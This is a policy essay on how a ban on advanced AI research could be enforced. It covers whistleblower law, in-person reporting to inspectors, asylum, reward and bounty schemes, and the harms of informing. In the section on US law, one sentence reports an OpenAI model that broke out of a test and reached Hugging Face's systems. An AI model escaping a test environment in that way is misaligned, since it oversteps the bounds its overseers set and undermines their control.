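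Companies have since changed some of their rules. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard severance agreements and said it wouldn't enforce the old ones. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. In that month's AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was still the only major developer to have published its full policy. The institute also scored companies on whether their secrecy agreements can block safety reports. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero. Written policies are a limited safeguard, and AIWI warns that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

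The employees who signed the letter under their own names have mostly stayed in the field. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. William Saunders testified to the US Senate in September 2024, and he and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Their careers may reassure others who are considering speaking out, but the letter was a general warning. Future employers may react differently to someone who exposes a particular illegal project, since that could send colleagues to prison.

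### What the law protects

American law doesn't clearly protect someone who warns about dangerous AI work that is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no single federal law covers private-sector whistleblowers and that most states, though not New York, protect only people who report illegal conduct. It gives the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

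California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

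Yet the law protects few people. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report must meet the same high threshold for catastrophic risk that limits the law's incident reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Engineers who train models and technicians who maintain the cluster probably aren't covered, although either would be more likely than a safety specialist to notice a banned run.

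A training ban would solve much of this problem. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law. Once large training runs were illegal, it would protect both the engineer and the technician. A research ban would leave more doubt about what is illegal. For example, a researcher on a permitted medical project might find a method that makes general-purpose models much better, and the team might keep working on it. Colleagues may think this is dangerous without knowing whether it is illegal. A law that protects reports based on a reasonable belief, even a mistaken one, would help them, and one that also covers dangerous but legal work would help more.

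The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Federal law has used the same wording for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also cancel secrecy agreements that prevent reports, stop employers from forcing cases into private arbitration, and award double back pay. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering the proposals in August.

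Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has extended the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and it protects anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials afterwards.

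| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill before Congress in August 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for safety risks | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Employees, contractors, former staff and others |
| Dangerous but legal work | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Generally no |

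The European system has a similar gap for work that is dangerous but legal. The AI Act also excludes systems built purely for military use and models built solely for scientific research. An engineer at a European military laboratory could report a secret project to the AI Office, but the office would have no authority to investigate.

### Proving retaliation

Legal protection is useful only if employees can enforce it. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer sued the company in California. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs an AI safety think tank.

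Sayidali and colleagues describe another dispute, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and employees thinking about speaking up can see how hard it would be to prove their own case.

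SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But a lawsuit can take years, and a researcher who wins one may struggle to find another job in a small field. A ban would shrink the field further by making most of the work illegal.

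### A channel that a government can't block

An encrypted website gives many company employees enough protection to report violations. It gives much less to someone on a state project whose government controls the computers and films the office. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect a person whose own machine is compromised, and a security service may notice the visit to the site.

Baker and colleagues propose that staff report in person. The state under inspection would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that foreign inspectors had physically secured. All of these employees would go, and every visit would last the same time, so that no one could tell from the visits who had spoken.

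The interviews would require few inspectors. If 5,000 technical staff each made four half-hour visits a year, the interviews would take 10,000 hours, or the working time of about six inspectors. Inspectors could not practically invite everyone at a supplier such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so they would have to choose those most likely to know something.

During a visit, inspectors could also help employees notice violations they didn't know about. Baker and colleagues describe a room with a computer containing the company's declarations, such as its training code and the amount of computing power each project used. An employee would read the parts about their own work. Company representatives and inspectors would be present but unable to see the screen. The inspectors would take away only a short digital fingerprint of the files, to confirm that the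 company had made the same declarations elsewhere. The employee could then tell the inspectors whether the declarations matched what had happened.

These rules also limit what inspectors learn. Both sides would agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask. An employee could describe a violation and suggest where to look, but couldn't hand over models, data or code. If an inspector pressed for trade secrets, the employee could tell the company.

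A dishonest state might send impostors, or leave the most important people off the list. Inspectors could test whether visitors knew what their jobs required and compare the list with published papers and social media. Specialists in attacking computer hardware would be easier to check than most, because there are few of them. One researcher estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 people working on hardware security, including students. But someone recruited straight from university into a military laboratory may have no public record, and inspectors would then have no reason to ask for them.

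Scher would also have five or more employees from different divisions of each declared organisation regularly sign a statement that it was doing no banned research and planning none. Employees asked to sign who knew of a violation would have to lie in writing, refuse to sign or report it. This would make it harder for them to stay silent, though managers could choose signatories who knew nothing.

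### Asylum and the power to act

Whistleblowers on a state project may have to leave the country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system don't protect an informant whose own government retaliates. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require member states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and arrange safe transit. Retaliating against a whistleblower or revealing their identity without authority would violate the agreement. Secrecy and non-disparagement contracts could not block a report. These protections would cover contractors, suppliers and public officials as well as employees, if they acted in good faith and had credible information.

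The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Asylum would probably help most when a whistleblower was already abroad or could travel with family, because a state running a secret project can confiscate passports or keep relatives at home. Scher and colleagues also think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need a supplement before it clearly covered AI whistleblowers.

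Two other provisions of the draft could put whistleblowers at risk or waste their evidence. The new agency would have to protect their identities, but it would also have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. A report about a secret Chinese or American project would therefore go to the government of that country. Even with the whistleblower's name removed, the details might show which of a few dozen people had made the report. The agency would need an explicit exception for reports about either country.

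A whistleblower's report might also fail to bring about an inspection. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto the inspection of a secret site exposed on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. But an engineer deciding whether to risk prison might reasonably expect the report to lead to a diplomatic dispute instead of an inspection.

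### Inspection by the people

The idea that citizens should help verify an arms agreement predates proposals to ban AI research. In 1958, *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study led by Seymour Melman at Columbia University, discussed "inspection by the people". Under this scheme, governments would encourage everyone to report secret weapons production to an international inspectorate. The study included a poll by the sociologist William Evan that asked people in several countries whether they would report such production in their own country.

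The physicist Joseph Rotblat developed the idea of citizen reporting, which he called "societal verification", in a 1993 book on a world without nuclear weapons. He had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and had agreed not to tell his colleagues why. He later argued that technical inspection could never be complete. Under his plan, a disarmament treaty would require every country to pass a law giving citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He expected scientists and technicians to be especially useful, since a secret programme would need to recruit them.

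One objection is that many people would see such a report as treason. Rotblat hoped that loyalty to humanity would come to outweigh loyalty to a country, but a government that disagrees can imprison the whistleblower, as Israel did with Vanunu. Even if domestic law protected whistleblowers, prosecutors might charge them with revealing military secrets. Such a scheme also works unevenly, because citizens of an open state can speak much more safely than those of a closed one.

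Ordinary citizens may also not recognise a violation. An electrician could report that an old warehouse was drawing enough power for thousands of chips, and a lorry driver might notice an unusual delivery, but neither could tell whether a researcher's code contained a banned training method. Rotblat's proposal therefore suits a training ban better than a research ban, where most of the useful witnesses would be specialists.

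Other countries can treat a lack of reports as good evidence that a state is complying only if many people would know about a violation and could report it safely. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would face a 63% chance of a report within a year. After a year without one, they should lower their estimate to about 4%. If the chance of a report were only 10%, they should lower it only to about 9%.

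The MIRI draft keeps part of Rotblat's idea. Anyone with relevant information could report to the international agency and receive protection, but private citizens would have no duty to report. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could also pay whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

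## Paying informants

Legal protection limits what insiders lose by reporting a violation, but many need a stronger reason to take the risk, and governments can offer them money. Some reward schemes pay for information and leave enforcement to officials, while others let private people bring the case themselves. The economist Robin Hanson would leave nearly all detection and prosecution to people working for profit.

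### Awards for tips

The SEC pays informants for tips about financial crime, but investigates and brings the cases itself. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an informant qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The reward is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects.

By September 2024, the SEC's whistleblower programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion. National Law Review's *Highlights from the SEC Office of the Whistleblower 2024 Report to Congress* (2024) reports that 47 people received over $255 million that year. Awards fell to just over $60 million in fiscal 2025. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that they then partly recovered to more than $158 million, which brings the total to about $2.4 billion.

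An informant's chance of being paid depends on how many cases the SEC chooses to bring. In 2026 the number of cases fell to 348, and the money they produced fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Payment also depends on whether the offender has any money. In one 2025 case, an informant identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money.

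Both limits matter for a ban on AI research. A small group with one server might never face a $1 million sanction, and a secret state project won't pay a fine. Rewards for exposing either would have to come from public funds.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to deal with dishonest military suppliers, gives informants more power. Anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department may take over the case or leave the informant to pursue it. The informant usually receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the department joins, and 25–30% if it doesn't. Informants filed 979 of these suits in fiscal 2024, then a record.

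Informants can receive very large rewards. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* describes the case of Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, who spent seven years documenting payments meant to steer doctors towards its drugs. Biogen settled for $900 million in 2022, and Bawduniak received about $266 million.

Money seems to bring insiders forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The government pays many healthcare bills, so the False Claims Act, which rewards whistleblowers, often applies there. Healthcare also differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

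Scientific fraud is a closer parallel to illegal research than kickbacks are. In *Bounty Hunters for Science*, Said (2025) points out that investors betting against a drug company paid the scientist who found doctored images in influential Alzheimer's research. He proposes SEC-style rewards for exposing fraud in federally funded science, with larger ones for students who report their own supervisors. That scientist could work from published papers, but a covert AI project publishes nothing, so a reward would have to persuade someone inside it to come forward.

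### Texas's abortion law

In 2021, Texas Senate Bill 8 (SB 8) banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy but barred state officials from enforcing the ban. Instead, almost anyone could sue a person who performed such an abortion or helped a patient obtain one, even without any connection to the patient. A successful plaintiff would receive at least $10,000 per abortion plus legal costs. Defendants who won could not recover their own legal costs.

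Clinics largely stopped providing the banned abortions on 1 September, the day the law took effect. Texas recorded about 5,400 abortions that August and about 2,200 in September. Some patients had hurried to get appointments before the deadline, but the September total was still about half that of a year earlier.

The first suits came only late that month, after Alan Braid, a San Antonio doctor, announced in *The Washington Post* that he had broken the law. A Texas judge dismissed one of them in December 2022 because the plaintiff had suffered no harm. By then the law had shaped clinics' behaviour for more than a year. Even when a federal judge briefly blocked SB 8 in October 2021, many clinics stayed cautious, because plaintiffs could later sue over abortions performed during the block if a higher court lifted it.

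Many Texans sought abortions elsewhere. University of Texas researchers counted nearly 1,400 a month at clinics in other states during the last four months of 2021, and others ordered pills online.

SB 8 is good evidence that the threat of private lawsuits can stop organisations that operate openly. Clinics have addresses and licences, and one lost case could have led to hundreds more. A declared AI company is exposed in the same way, but a covert project is much safer because a plaintiff has to know whom to sue.

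### Hanson's fine-insured bounty

SB 8 covers one offence, but *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (Hanson, 2018) proposed private enforcement for nearly all of criminal law. Hanson later called the scheme a fine-insured bounty system.

The state would still define each crime, and would also set a fine and a bounty for it. Courts would still decide who was guilty. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019), Hanson sets the fine at the harm done by one more crime, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If a crime does $100,000 of harm and one offender in four gets caught, the fine is $400,000 before adding enforcement costs.

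Private bounty hunters would look for violations at their own expense. A hunter who found one would gather evidence and try to convince a court, and would receive the bounty only after a conviction. Hunters could also pursue other hunters and the police, which Hanson hopes would stop enforcers from protecting each other. Hunters would have to pay for any harm they caused while investigating.

Most people can't pay fines of that size, so everyone would need an insurer able to pay millions of dollars for them. Going without insurance would be the only crime with an official punishment other than a fine. Insurers would charge risky customers more and could offer discounts to those who accepted restrictions. *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson's short summary of the scheme, mentions curfews, ankle bracelets and letting the insurer read a customer's emails. Customers could also agree in advance to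 be imprisoned or exiled if convicted, or to share liability with friends.

Hanson argues mainly that competition would improve policing as it improves other industries. In *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, he likens today's system to a state-run food supply, which is inefficient and adapts poorly to individual needs. His scheme would also end the discretion that lets police ignore crimes by their friends or neglect poor districts. But police can also use discretion to overlook a harmless mistake, and a bounty hunter paid for convictions would have no reason to do so.

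### From crime in general to AI research

Andrew Quinn wrote about AI bounties in 2022, and a pseudonymous essay applied Hanson's scheme to AI research in April 2023, according to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*. The essay imagines that Arkansas fines anyone $1,000 for trying to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turns them in. Its author called the idea a "hare-brained scheme".

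The essay claims that the scheme scales because even a weak suspicion is worth money. A person who has bought many graphics chips might pay a higher insurance premium, as a driver who runs red lights does, and anyone who knew about the purchases could sell that information to insurers or hunters. The essay also claims that the scheme discourages research. The few people who can advance AI have other well-paid careers open to them, so most would rather change jobs than work alone and in fear.

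Coworkers would also become a danger to each other. If every participant were fined, an engineer who reported a team of 30 would collect 30 bounties. Each new colleague would add another possible informant and another bounty for the others to claim.

Extinction Bounties, a website that names no author, has since developed the idea into a fuller proposal. The proposal covers only technologies that might end human civilisation, on the grounds that Hanson's scheme is too strong for everyday law. The site's *Compare and Contrast* describes a bounty close to 100% of the fine, whereas Hanson expects the fine to be much larger than the bounty. The site presents its numbers and examples as research hypotheses, and no government has tried the scheme.

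| | Who can claim | Who brings the case | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | People with original information | The SEC | 10–30% of sanctions collected |
| False Claims Act | People who know of fraud against the government | The informant or the Justice Department | Usually 15–30% of the money recovered |
| Texas SB 8 | Almost anyone except state officials | The plaintiff | At least $10,000 |
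| Hanson's scheme | Any bounty hunter | The hunter | A set bounty, smaller than the fine |
| Extinction Bounties | Anyone, from any country | The hunter | Nearly the whole fine |

### How large the fine must be

Suppose a researcher can earn $1 million from a banned project and has a 5% chance of being caught and convicted. The fine must exceed $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million, to meet the deterrence condition.

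If the researcher owns $2 million, a court can't collect more than that. The expected loss is then 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, which is a tenth of the expected gain. Raising the official fine to $200 million wouldn't increase the expected loss. The authorities could raise the chance of conviction to more than 50%, so that a $2 million fine would be enough. Otherwise they need prison sentences or a third party to guarantee the fine.

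Hanson chooses a guarantor and makes insurance compulsory. Extinction Bounties leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, since few people would ever come close to committing the offence. Its *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* accepts ordinary prison as a fallback for offenders who can't pay, and suggests that prisoners might work off the debt remotely.

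Fines based on harm would be much larger. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction corresponds to $82 billion. It considers this unpayable and suggests a fine of about $1 million, which bounty hunters could claim again if the work continued, perhaps for each person and each day. At that rate, twenty people who continued for 30 days would owe $600 million in total.

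A single fine of $1 million would deter very little if offenders were hard to catch. With a 5% chance of conviction, the expected fine would be $50,000, so any larger gain would outweigh it. According to the site, bounty hunters would push detection close to 100%. The record of secret weapons programmes gives reason to doubt this, although nobody offered insiders in those programmes large rewards for talking.

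### What insurers would want to know

Insurance guarantees that the $20 million fine is paid, but it can also destroy the deterrent. Suppose an insurer believes that one customer in 1,000 is doing banned work but can't tell which one. That customer has a 5% chance of being fined $20 million, which is an expected fine of $1 million, so the insurer covers its losses by charging every customer about $1,000. The offender then pays $1,000 instead of facing an expected fine of $1 million.

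The offender loses that advantage only if the insurer can identify high-risk customers. If the insurer thinks a customer has a 10% chance of doing banned work, it should charge $100,000. If it were certain, it would charge the full $1 million, which would cancel the gain. The insurer could also write penalties into the contract, but it would still need to know what each customer was doing in order to price the policy properly.

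For AI researchers, that would mean their chip purchases, cloud accounts, code, employers and collaborators. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* predicts that insurers will vet applicants aggressively and then require live data feeds and activity logs. In its fictional example from another industry, the underwriter asks for a quarter of a scientist's salary and the power to shut down equipment remotely.

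Customers could refuse to share their logs, but refusing would look suspicious. Those with nothing to hide would share theirs to get a discount, so insurers would see the rest as riskier and raise their premiums. According to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, bounty hunters would also notice when an insurer dropped a client. A researcher who valued privacy could therefore pay a higher premium and have a bounty hunter investigate her.

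Extinction Bounties presents this as an alternative to centralised surveillance. The government might collect less data, but researchers would still have to give their logs to private companies to keep working.

The insurer's interests also change once a crime has happened. It saves money by preventing crimes, but a conviction costs it $20 million, so after a crime it gains if nobody finds the evidence. A commenter on *Who Vouches For You?* made this objection and added that insurers might avoid keeping records that a bounty hunter could demand.

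### Planted evidence

Informants who earn money from convictions have a reason to frame people. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* replies that baseless accusations earn nothing, because bounty hunters are paid only if they prove the offence. This rule deters careless accusations better than it deters planting evidence, which is done to secure a conviction. An engineer with access to a shared server could run a banned job from a colleague's account and then report it.

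Hanson would make faking evidence a serious crime and expects courts to be sceptical of both sides. He also notes in *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* that Rome and England widely used bounty hunters. People abused the English rewards. From the 1690s, the government paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber. In the 1750s, the authorities exposed a gang led by Stephen Macdaniel that had drawn young men into staged robberies and then collected the rewards for convicting them.

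SEC-style awards create the same temptation, since a $20 million sanction could earn an informant $6 million. But SEC investigators examine the evidence before they bring a case, and they get no share of the award. The SEC can also permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, as it did to five claimants in 2025. Those checks still take work, as two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received that year.

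### Extortion and hush money

An informant may earn more by accepting a bribe than by reporting a violation. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine, of which the informant would receive $10 million. If the laboratory instead pays the informant $15 million to stay silent, the informant makes $5 million more, the laboratory saves $35 million, and the work continues.

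Hanson points to several obstacles to such deals. Another hunter may find the same evidence, and the blackmailer can come back for more or may be recording the conversation. He would nevertheless ban most contact between hunters and insurers when the fine is much larger than the bounty, though this would keep a hunter who learns of a planned crime from warning the insurer in time to prevent it. In *Designing Crime Bounties*, he also suggests giving each case to the hunter whom a betting market expects to recover the most in fines. Taking bribes would then damage a hunter's record. He still considered the problem serious enough to keep looking for other solutions.

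As the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974, paying a bounty hunter the whole fine leaves no room for a bribe, because no offender would pay more than the fine for silence. But this creates a loophole if offenders can report themselves. A researcher could confess through a friend, pay the fine, get the same money back as the bounty, and keep the profit from the research. Extinction Bounties describes self-reporting as useful because it breaks up criminal groups. Hanson would lower the fine for offenders who turn themselves in instead of paying them a bounty, but courts would still have to recognise when a friend is acting for the offender.

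In the site's own fictional example of insurance, the insurer's staff buy evidence against a reckless company, keep it in a vault, and reportedly sell it back to the founder in a private deal after the company fails.

SEC-style awards leave even more room for hush money, since the informant receives at most 30% of the sanction. On a $20 million sanction, any payment between $6 million and $20 million would leave both the informant and the company better off. But the SEC forbids companies to obstruct reports, and a company that pays one informant can't be sure that any other employees who know the secret will stay silent.

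A weaker form of extortion works against innocent people. If defending a case costs $200,000, a defendant may pay $50,000 to settle a false claim. SB 8's rule on legal costs made this worse, because even a defendant who won would have lost money. Under the SEC programme, an informant can't start a case, so the threat is much weaker.

### Bounty hunters who spy

Hanson admitted in his original post that he was "not sure how to handle privacy". In his later post, he warned that giving many hunters special powers to investigate could greatly reduce everyone's privacy. One of his answers is to let each person's insurance contract set how much evidence hunters may see, with higher fines for people who choose more privacy.

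Hunters on an AI case would want private code, messages and records of chip use. The 2023 essay notes that someone whose virus recorded chip activity on many computers would have valuable information to sell. The law could bar payment for evidence that a hunter obtained illegally. It would be harder to stop a hunter from buying the same information through several intermediaries, or from befriending a researcher's flatmate.

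SEC-style awards carry less of this risk, because they give informants no special powers and mostly attract people who already know something. An employee may still copy far more files than the case requires. Officials would see that material during an investigation, but they wouldn't need to share it with competing bounty hunters.

### Vague offences and lawful safety research

A bounty hunter needs a clear offence to look for. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would leave the details of the AI offence "a little fuzzy". Existing models and tools built on them would generally be legal, while training a more powerful model probably wouldn't be. That may be enough to identify a huge training run, but it gives little guidance to a researcher whose new method makes small models slightly more efficient.

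Vague wording is less dangerous under the SEC model, because the agency can decline a weak case and publish guidance. Under Hanson's scheme or SB 8, a person could follow the official interpretation and still be taken to court by someone who hoped a judge would read the law differently.

Safety research would be especially vulnerable, because studying how a model works can also reveal how to improve it. Suppose a safety researcher's project is lawful, but an insurer sees a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a court will decide otherwise. With a $20 million fine, insurance would cost at least $20,000 a year. The insurer would lose money if the project led to a conviction and gain nothing if it made AI safer, so it might refuse to cover it. Extinction Bounties acknowledges that large fines and poor definitions could stop useful work, including AI safety research.

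Written approval would reduce the problem. Researchers could submit their plans to a body like the one in the MIRI draft, and its approval would protect them from bounty claims as long as they followed the plan. Bounty hunters could then concentrate on unregistered work. But officials would again decide which research could go ahead, and scientists would have to wait for an answer before trying an idea.

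## False accusations, distrust and abandoned research

Written approval protects researchers who ask for it, but a colleague can still report them by mistake or out of spite, and they can lose months of work before an investigation clears them. Enforcement can also lead people whom nobody reports to drop lawful projects or stop speaking freely. The best evidence on these harms comes from a dictatorship, a campaign against espionage, mass surveillance and political policing. It is more useful for understanding how informing can go wrong than for predicting how often it would go wrong under an AI ban in a democracy.

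### How many of the accused would be guilty

Suppose 50 of 50,000 AI researchers are breaking a ban. Colleagues report 80% of the violators and wrongly report 1% of everyone else. That makes 40 correct reports and about 500 mistaken ones, so only about 7% of the people reported are guilty.

In general,

share guilty = (V × s) ÷ (V × s + I × f)

where V is the number of violators, I is the number of innocent people, and s and f are the shares of each group that colleagues report. The innocent outnumber the violators by 999 to one, so f matters far more than s. If colleagues reported every violator, the share would rise only to 9%. If they wrongly reported 0.1% of innocent people instead of 1%, it would rise to 44%.

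The definition of the offence strongly affects f. A rule on chip use gives colleagues a number to check, so they might wrongly report one innocent person in 10,000. Under a rule on the content of ideas, they would have to judge whether a method would advance frontier AI, which its inventor may not know, so they might miss half the violators and wrongly report 5% of everyone else. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI research.

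| Offence | Violators reported | Innocent people reported | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using too many chips | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Original example | 40 | 500 | 7% |
| Working on prohibited ideas | 25 | 2,500 | 1% |

The two rules wouldn't catch the same people, because a chip limit misses anyone who works on a single server. But where the limit does apply, investigators can settle most reports from usage records, perhaps in a day. To settle a report about ideas, they may have to take a researcher's laptop, read her notes and find an expert who understands them.

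Investigation removes many mistakes. Suppose investigators clear 99% of the innocent people reported and charge 80% of the guilty. In the original example, they would charge 32 violators and five innocent people. Under the rule on ideas, with the same accuracy, they would charge 20 violators and 25 innocent people. They would probably be less accurate under that rule, because they would face the same question that confused the colleagues.

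Even a mistaken report that leads to no further action is a burden when reporting continues for years. If each innocent researcher has a 1% chance of being reported each year, independent of other years, about a quarter will be reported at least once during a 30-year career.

### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population. At the same rate, a field of 50,000 researchers would contain 420 informers. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Their reports could keep a student out of university or block an employee's promotion without a trial.

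*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the lasting effects by comparing counties with different numbers of informers. A simple comparison would mislead if the Stasi recruited more people in places that were already distrustful or poor, so the paper compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties could have similar economies but very different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy while Berlin controlled nearly everything else. The paper also predicts each county's informer density from the rest of its district, which reduces the influence of local conditions.

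On average, 0.38% of a county's residents were informers who actively spied, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%. Lichter and colleagues linked these figures to a survey that began following East Germans in June 1990, matching people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. They report effects for a one-standard-deviation increase in this share, or 0.14 percentage points.

An increase of that size lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. With the same increase, monthly income was €84 lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, or a little over three months in 20 years. They were also less likely to become self-employed. Lower levels of education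 seem to explain much of the economic damage.

The study's evidence about research is less direct. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an early version, also reported fewer patents per person in counties with more informers. That result deserves little weight because *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021), the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, omits patents from its summary of the main findings.

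The border design makes this stronger evidence than the many personal accounts of suspicion in East Germany, but it can't separate the effect of informers from that of other surveillance. Districts also differed in how heavily they tapped telephones, for example, and the study uses the number of informers as a measure of the Stasi's work as a whole. Every county in the comparison was also part of a dictatorship, so the study can't show how a few hundred informants would affect a profession in a country with independent courts and a free press. It does suggest that distrust can outlast the institution that caused it, which matters for a pause that governments intend to be temporary.

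### The China Initiative

The closest precedent for policing scientists in a democracy is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to stop economic espionage. In many of its academic cases, prosecutors instead accused scientists of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for federal grants.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen, or about one in six. Not being charged doesn't prove innocence, however. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 people charged across the whole programme, including cases outside universities. Of these, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Some of the other defendants were still awaiting trial or were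 abroad, so the conviction rate is also a poor measure of how many were innocent.

Some of the violations were real. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. Other cases failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, but the university had already dismissed him.

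Many scientists lost their jobs without facing a criminal case. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, ran a parallel inquiry into foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists under scrutiny had lost their jobs. A research ban could lead to similar dismissals, since a university that fears losing its licence or funding may dismiss a suspect long before a court hears the evidence.

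The programme also frightened people nobody had accused. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again.

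Of the 445 who planned to avoid federal grants, 84% said this was because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% because they worried that work with Chinese colleagues would make them suspects. Under a research ban, a careless scientist could commit a paperwork offence just by forgetting to register a plan. If the penalty is criminal, people may avoid any work that requires a form.

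These percentages are probably too high for the whole group. Nobody had a complete list of such scientists to sample from at random, and people who felt strongly were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that both biases they identify would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. In the previous year, during the pandemic, 83% had been insulted outside work, and 65% of those surveyed named anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as named government investigations. The link between fear of doing research and thoughts of leaving remained after adjusting for insults, and two other surveys gave similar results.

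Scientists' actions are harder to establish than their fears. Xie and colleagues traced scientists' movements through the affiliations listed on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning to China each year as in 2005–2010. By 2021 it was five to six times as many in most fields, but the return of junior life scientists had slowed. Chinese universities had been using money and prestige to attract scientists for years, so only part of the later increase can be due to the initiative, and the pandemic disrupted travel. The number who left was very small compared with the number who stayed.

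Even a few departures could matter for AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who had run a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back, but that is weak evidence of why he returned. If a harshly enforced ban drove specialists to a country outside the agreement, it would strengthen the projects it was meant to prevent.

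### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

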